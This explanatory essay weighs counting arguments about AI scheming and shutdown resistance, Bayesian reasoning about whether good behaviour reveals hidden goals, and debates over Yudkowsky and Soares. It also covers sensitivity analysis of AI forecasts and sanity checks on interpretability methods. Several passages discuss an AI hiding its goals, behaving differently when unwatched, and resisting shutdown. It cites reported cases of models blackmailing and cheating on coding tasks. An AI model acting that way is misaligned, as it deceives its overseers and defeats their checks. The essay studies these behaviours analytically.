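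Gallow's result is also partly built into its assumptions. The random desires apply to complete descriptions of the world, including what the AI did along the way, so an AI may dislike earning money as easily as it likes what money buys. That assumption almost guarantees a weaker reason to seek money. Someone who expects an AI to care mainly about results, such as the number of patients cured, would find more convergence. The range of goals we consider possible therefore affects how much the conclusion depends on the AI's particular goal.

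Thorstad shows that the theorem also depends on how we list outcomes. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with nine harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. There the AI counts sheep forever, and it can move between the states but never leave. Nine of the 12 outcomes are now in Dreamland, so by the same counting the AI ends up there 75% of the time. If that is right, developers can easily solve the shutdown problem by adding harmless states. But if a clever AI would regard the nine kinds of sheep-counting as much the same, we can't count outcomes without knowing something about its goal, because the goal determines which differences matter to it.

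### Would the same reasoning show that AI can't learn?

Researchers use a similar argument about scheming, which means pretending to have the goals developers want in order to gain power later. In a later report, *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith explains that almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well during training, while an AI that behaves well for other reasons needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which the possibility deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer.

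Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't learn. Suppose a network is trained to label the numbers from 0 to 4 as odd or even, and then has to label the numbers from 5 to 9. Only one of the 32 possible labelings is right, so if all were equally likely, the network would get all five numbers right about 3% of the time.

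Their real example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems out of 100 million. Among the functions that fit those 992 problems, the share that also gets most other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate, yet the network did well on new problems. In another experiment, researchers found networks that scored almost perfectly on their training examples but were less than 53% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed near these networks and ended at one with 98.5% accuracy.

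Philosophers say that an argument like this "proves too much". We can test an argument by applying it to a case where we already know the answer. If it gives the wrong answer there, either a step is faulty or the two cases differ in a way that matters. LaLonde similarly tested regression methods by comparing them with a randomised trial. Gyges gives another known case in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Creationists count all the possible proteins, note that very few would work, and conclude that evolution couldn't have found any. They are wrong because natural selection keeps what works and doesn't have to find it in one random draw.

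Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (May 2026) explains the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random goal" is just as unclear until we know what process selects the goals.

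### What survives of the counting argument

Several people who commented on Belrose and Pope's essay thought it attacked the wrong kind of counting. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so we should give simple rules more weight. Weighting rules this way fixes the odd-number example. Suppose each extra bit needed to write a rule down halves its weight. If the right rule takes 5 bits and the other 31 take 20 bits each, the right rule gets 99.9% of the weight.

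But then the weights matter more than the count. Suppose the goal that developers want takes 25 bits, and a million unwanted goals take 30 bits each. Together, the unwanted goals get over 99.99% of the weight. If they take 50 bits each, they get only about 3%. Nobody knows figures like these for a neural network.

One of the commenters also pointed out that researchers can detect when a network has merely memorised its examples, because it fails on new ones. A schemer would get the new ones right too, to pass the test. The success of neural networks is therefore strong evidence that they don't just memorise, but much weaker evidence that an AI able to plan and deceive won't scheme. This seems to me the best reply to Belrose and Pope, although it assumes that the AI has that ability and a goal worth hiding.

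They doubt the second part. They think an AI learns habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is only our name for a pattern in its behaviour. If they are right, the network has no separate place that training could fill with one of a million goals. They also note that neural networks tend to change their output gradually as the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument doesn't justify nearly that much confidence, because a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence against it.

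The looser argument does better in one respect. People had reason to expect large networks to overfit before researchers knew how to prevent it, but they were wrong to think that the number of bad solutions made the problem hopeless. In a video game experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the AI learned the wrong goal: it ran right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this.

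In the discussion of the 2026 post, a commenter argued that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any list of goals, unless someone had drawn up the list to favour them. The post's author replied that very few of the possible genomes for creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse would code for legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author agreed that counting goals is some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers train AI.

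### Evidence that both sides expect

Whether an AI's behaviour can settle the matter depends on what each side expected to see. Bayes' rule says how much an observation should change our mind:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the claim is true)/(chance if it is false)

Suppose we start with a 10% probability that an AI is scheming, or odds of 1 to 9. The chances below are invented.

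| Observation | Chance if it is scheming | Chance if it isn't | Probability of scheming afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well in ordinary use | 99% | 99% | 10% |
| Behaves well when it believes nobody is watching | 50% | 99% | 5% |
| Misbehaves when it believes nobody is watching | 50% | 1% | 85% |

The first row leaves the probability unchanged, however many times we repeat it, as long as both chances stay equal. In the other two rows, good behaviour lowers the probability and bad behaviour raises it. The probability can't rise in both cases, because the possible new probabilities have to average to the starting 10%, as they did for the forecasters in the 2023 study.

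It is inconsistent to treat good behaviour as a sign of cunning and bad behaviour as a sign of malice, but it can be reasonable to say that good behaviour is uninformative. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but poor evidence about what a much more capable AI would want, because an AI hiding bad goals would refuse too.

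Anyone who says that good behaviour is uninformative still needs a basis for their starting probability. For many people, that basis was an argument that counts possible goals. If that argument fails and evidence from behaviour can't replace it, they should be much less certain.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and the office cookies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained with anything like today's methods will end up with strange preferences that nobody intended, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no observation of current AI could count against this. (The three are co-founders of Mechanize, an AI company.)

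Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's friendly words are not much evidence about what is going on inside it, because developers trained it until it said such things. They also argue that many different goals could make an AI play a friendly role, and that most of them would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker could have many reasons, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that plan seriously without specific evidence.

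This is another test for proving too much, but we know from long experience that poisoners are rare among colleagues, and we have no such record for AIs more capable than people. Suppose one colleague in a million is a poisoner, and that a poisoner would certainly bring cookies while other people have a 5% chance of doing so. Bringing cookies then makes a colleague 20 times as likely to be a poisoner, but the chance is still only 1 in 50,000. Barnett and colleagues are right that the number of possible motives proves little, but their example is convincing mostly because we already know that colleagues are rarely poisoners.

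Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence. Their online appendix lists cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", which they say fit their theory better than the view that AI is easy to make nice. If so, an absence of such cases would have counted against their theory. Suppose the chance of seeing cases like these by 2025 was 60% if their theory was true and 20% if the rival view was true. Seeing them would then triple the odds in favour of their theory, and not seeing them would have halved those odds. It is fair to ask whether Yudkowsky and Soares would have accepted the lower odds.

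Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are human, not alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler. This is a good objection to the word "alien", but it is less reassuring about the danger, because a superintelligent AI with ordinary human selfishness could also be disastrous.

They also say that if the theory were true, we would expect to catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. But an AI too weak to succeed has little reason to try, and a capable one would hide its plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure only when AI becomes strong enough to win, and they think developers will have just one chance to get it right. On that view, both sides should expect to have seen no plots so far.

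Their confidence therefore has to come from theory, particularly from a comparison with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who also want other things, such as ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this comparison is weak. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They compare training to upbringing instead. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

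### Does "unfalsifiable" mean "false"?

A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to their insistence on empirical evidence, and a theory can indeed be true even if nobody can test it. *When Is "Unfalsifiable Implies False" Incorrect?* describes a hypothetical group of people who have always lived in an underground bunker. They see things fall but never see two objects attract each other, so Newton's theory of gravity looks needlessly complicated to them even though it is true.

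But people in the bunker would have no good reason to be 95% sure of Newton's theory either. They would do better to look for an experiment that could distinguish it from "things fall down". Henry Cavendish did such an experiment indoors in the 1790s, when he measured the attraction between lead balls.

Some defenders of Yudkowsky say that the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to optimists. If two theories predict the same thing about current AI, observing it can't favour either one, so optimists have no more right than pessimists to claim it as evidence. This is correct when the theories agree, but it doesn't help a theory that avoids making predictions. Suppose an optimist gives some result a 90% chance, and a pessimist says it could go either way, which amounts to 50%. If the result happens, the odds nearly double in the optimist's favour, and the optimist should get credit for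 having risked being wrong. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift by a factor of five towards the pessimist.

### What would change an optimist's mind?

Optimists can make the same mistake. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them. They point out that language models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5. If an optimist takes good behaviour as proof that AI is safe, and bad behaviour as proof that developers are finding the problems in time, no behaviour could count against the optimist's view. Optimists could avoid this by naming in advance some results that would worry them, such as a fix that removed a problem only in the situations where developers had looked for it.

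In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits.

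The first result should reduce confidence that training is a useless guide to behaviour elsewhere. Suppose someone gave that view a 50% chance of being right, and thought such a result had a 20% chance of occurring if the view was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the result, they should give the view a 25% chance. The result is even stronger evidence against strict counting arguments, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every way of behaving outside training were equally likely. But it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a far more capable AI would scheme, since a schemer would also do well on the test.

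The result for direct training should worry Barnett and colleagues. Training on cases like the ones a model failed is the most obvious way to fix a problem, and here it mostly improved the test score. The result doesn't refute their view, because the separate audits revealed the shortcoming and other training worked better. But it means developers can't judge a fix by the test that exposed the problem.

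In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This counts against Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalise the way people want. It fits better with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers can't predict which preferences training will produce.

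It doesn't favour Yudkowsky and Soares on every point, though. A model that behaves well in one context and badly in another might be hiding a single goal, but it might also have learned separate habits for separate situations, as Belrose and Pope expect. Lindsey's remark is also a general judgement without figures, so it should persuade people less than an experiment that both sides had made predictions about.

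## How can one find the assumption that holds an answer fixed?

Predictions made in advance can test a model, just as they can test a theory. Anyone with a forecast's code can write down how the forecast should change with each input, then run the code to check.

### Six tests on an invented forecast

Suppose someone sends us a program that forecasts when AI will reach a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. It has four inputs: today's horizon (40 hours), the time the next doubling will take (four months), the yearly growth in computing, and a list of past AIs with their release dates and horizons. The program's answer is 16 months.

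Before running the program again, we write down which inputs should change the date and in which direction. A shorter horizon today should delay the date, and so should slower growth in computing. Without a written prediction, we could probably explain whatever the program does.

Next we change each input to an absurd value, as critics did when they set the starting horizon in AI 2027's model to 15 nanoseconds. Then we replace the data with noise, here by shuffling the past AIs' release dates to remove the trend.

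| Test | What we expected | What the program gives |
|---|---|---|
| Today's horizon is one second | Years later | 10 months later |
| The next doubling takes four years | A much longer wait | 12 times the wait |
| Computing stops growing | Later | No change |
| Shuffled release dates | No usable date | No change |

Only the doubling time affects the answer as we expected. To find out why, we trace each input through the code. A quick way to start is to delete an input, because a program that still runs without it probably never uses it. No formula uses the growth in computing, and the program uses the list of past AIs only to draw a chart, much as AI 2027's simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Someone typed in the four months by hand. The calculation does use today's horizon, so its small effect needs another explanation.

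The fifth step is to change the structural assumptions. In the code, each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, and companies release an AI as soon as they have developed it. We change each assumption separately and run the program from both starting horizons.

| Change to the program | Wait from 40 hours | Wait from one second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 26 months | 10 months |
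| Companies take six months to release an AI | 22 months | 32 months | 10 months |
| Every doubling takes four months | 23 months | 91 months | 69 months |

Both changes move the original date by about the same amount, so the size of that move doesn't show which assumption holds the answer fixed. With the release delay, changing today's horizon still moves the date by only 10 months, but with steady doubling it moves the date by nearly six years. The assumption of shrinking doublings therefore holds the answer fixed.

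Finally, we run the model on past dates. We start from the 40 hours reported for November 2026 and work out what each curve implies for earlier AIs.

| | o3, April 2025 | GPT-2, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's measurement | 110 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Each doubling takes 15% less time | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
| Every doubling takes four months | 89 minutes | 0.014 seconds |

The program's curve overestimates GPT-2's time horizon by a factor of more than 100. Steady doubling every four months fits o3 well but underestimates GPT-2's horizon by a factor of more than 100, because horizons used to double more slowly. We have found the assumption that fixed the answer, but the obvious replacement also gets GPT-2 wrong.

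### Why changing one input at a time can mislead

Most of these tests changed one input and left the rest alone, which can miss inputs that affect the answer only when they change together. Suppose y = a × b, and our best guess for both a and b is zero. Raising either one to 1 leaves y at zero, so neither seems to matter, but raising both to 1 makes y equal 1.

Global sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying all the inputs together and working out how much of the variance in the output comes from each. The usual measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of a is the share of the variance we could expect to remove by learning a alone. The total index of a is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned everything except a. For two inputs these are

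first-order index of a = Var(E[y | a])/Var(y)

total index of a = E[Var(y | b)]/Var(y)

where E means an average and the bar means "given that we know".

Suppose y = a × b, where a and b are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so the variance of y is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If we learn a, the average of y is a × 0 = 0 whatever a is, so the first-order index of a is 0. If we learn b instead, the variance left in y is b² × 1/3. The average of b² is 1/3, so the variance left is 1/9 on average. This equals the original variance, so the total index of a is 1. By symmetry, b has the same two indices. All the variation in y therefore comes from the interaction between a and b.

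The indices depend on the range as well as the formula.

| Range of a and b | First-order index of each | Total index of each |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 9 to 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Changing one input at a time would do little harm if the inputs ranged from 9 to 11, because the formula is almost a straight line there. A plot can also reveal the problem. If we run the model a few thousand times with random inputs between −1 and 1 and plot y against a, the points form a bow tie. The average of y stays flat, but its spread grows as a moves away from zero.

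The problem gets worse with more inputs. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) picture all the combinations of three inputs as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points reached this way lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. In Davidson's takeoff model, the strange effect on early automation appeared only when two inputs changed together.

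Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. In 57 of them, researchers changed one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model, for which that method isn't valid. In another 125, either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear. The share of flawed papers is 65% if we count the unclear ones as flawed, 37% if we leave them out, and 20% if we count them as sound. Even 20% is bad for papers that other researchers copy, but the 65% figure mostly reflects poor reporting.

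*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of research on valuing flexible investments, still describes changing one factor at a time as the simplest and most common method. Its advantage is that any change in the output must come from the input we moved. Moving many inputs at once also makes models crash more often, though Saltelli and colleagues see this as a benefit because it exposes bugs. They also suspect that modellers avoid varying every input across its realistic range because the resulting range of outputs may be too wide to be useful, which tempts modellers to narrow the input ranges.

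A global analysis still doesn't vary a model's form, so it would miss the shrinking doublings in the invented forecast unless the analyst added a switch that picks the curve's shape at random in each run. A specification curve similarly varies the choices made in a regression.

### What happens when researchers scramble an AI

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 10,000 regions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, produces about 500 false alarms on average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on how neural networks work has a similar problem, because many methods find plausible explanations even in networks that have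 learned nothing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer, such as the bird in a photograph it labelled "junco". Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, while maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned.

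In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures. The networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new pictures, but some maps still highlighted the object convincingly. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a network, produced similar images.

The test has its own hidden assumption, that a good explanation will look different from the output of an edge detector. If a picture contains only one object, both will highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the right label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results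 can depend on how researchers randomise the weights. The original failures were real, but they show only that a map reveals little about the network when the picture has one object, not that the method never works.

More recent work concerns sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. To score a feature, researchers usually have one AI describe the texts that activate it and another use that description to predict where else it will be active.

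Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained model's embeddings (the numbers that represent each word or piece of a word), and others had random embeddings too. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent meaning.

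The control scored close to chance, but the random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. A random network still processes the same word the same way each time, so a feature can respond to one word and get a good score without the network having learned anything. Heap and colleagues then measured how many different words each feature responded to. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones. They concluded that the usual scores don't capture this difference, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

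Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. In the strongest of these versions, training could still turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees, so its directions were not fully random. Versions with completely frozen parts reconstructed the model's activity less well, scoring about 0.6 compared with 0.85.

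Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders had found. In the more realistic version, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. Forecasters can shuffle their data to test whether a model uses them at all. To test whether it uses them correctly, they can likewise give it invented data with a known trend and check that it finds the trend.

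*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) starts by listing what a good score should do, such as rise during training and give nearly the same result when researchers repeat the measurement. At some settings, two common scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Checking the scores against the expected direction exposed this fault, which a single measurement could not have done. The most reliable score used 113 datasets, compared with five in the older version of the same test.

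### Adjusting a model until its answer looks right

When forecasters adjust a model until its predicted date looks plausible, its answer partly reflects what they already believed. Readers who treat that answer as new evidence then count the same belief twice. Yudkowsky suspected that Biological Anchors had been adjusted in this way.

A forecast can be biased toward the date the forecaster expects even if every revision improves it. Suppose a correct version of the model would give 2040, but the forecaster expects 2030. The first draft has a bug that is equally likely to make the date ten years too early or ten years too late. If the draft gives 2050, the forecaster looks for a mistake, fixes the bug and publishes 2040. If it gives 2030, the forecaster sees no reason to look and publishes 2030. The published date is 2035 on average, five years too early.

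Sometimes an answer is a good reason to change the model. If a forecast gives a probability above 100%, it must contain a mistake. A very implausible answer can also justify a revision. Suppose three independent assumptions together guarantee that AI will do all research by 2028, and someone is 90% sure of each, and so 73% sure of all three. That person can't also give the conclusion a 5% chance, because a conclusion is at least as likely as the assumptions that guarantee it. They have to raise the 5% or lower the 73%, depending on how good their evidence is for each.

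Fitting a model to measurements is also different from fitting it to an opinion. The Black–Scholes formula for pricing options didn't match the prices traders paid, so economists relaxed its assumptions until it did. They had good reason to, but they then needed new prices to test the improved version.

Stating expectations beforehand makes it easier to tell these cases apart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), researchers used autoencoder features to match terms between databases and languages. They decided in advance to keep their title only if the learned features clearly beat random ones in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random features came close in at least eight, they would describe their contribution differently. The learned features won, and the result is more convincing because the researchers had already specified which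 results would count against them.

Particle physicists often hide their final result from themselves until they have finished checking the analysis. A forecaster could similarly decide which checks the code must pass before looking at the date the model gives, and keep a record of every version and its answer. The forecaster could also publish the model's answer separately from their overall view, as Lifland did when his model gave 2027 and his own median was 2030, so that readers can see how much of the forecast comes from judgement.

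### Where the tests can go wrong

An absurd value may lie outside the range a model was built for. Lifland fairly raised this objection to the 15-nanosecond test, but a milder test can often avoid it. In the invented forecast, measurement error could easily mean that today's horizon is 4 hours instead of 40. This change adds only 4.4 months to the wait, but would add 13 months if every doubling took the same time. The difference shows the effect of assuming that doublings get shorter.

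The tester's expectations can also be wrong. A student who expects a heavier pendulum to swing faster should look for a reason why the formula leaves out mass before reporting a fault, and would find that mass cancels.

A model can pass the tests and still be wrong. In the published version of their review, Saltelli and colleagues warn that a sensitivity analysis measures a parameter's importance in the equation, which may differ from its importance in nature. With steady doubling every four months, the invented forecast responds strongly to today's horizon, as we wanted, but it also implies that GPT-2 could handle only tasks that take a person a seventieth of a second.
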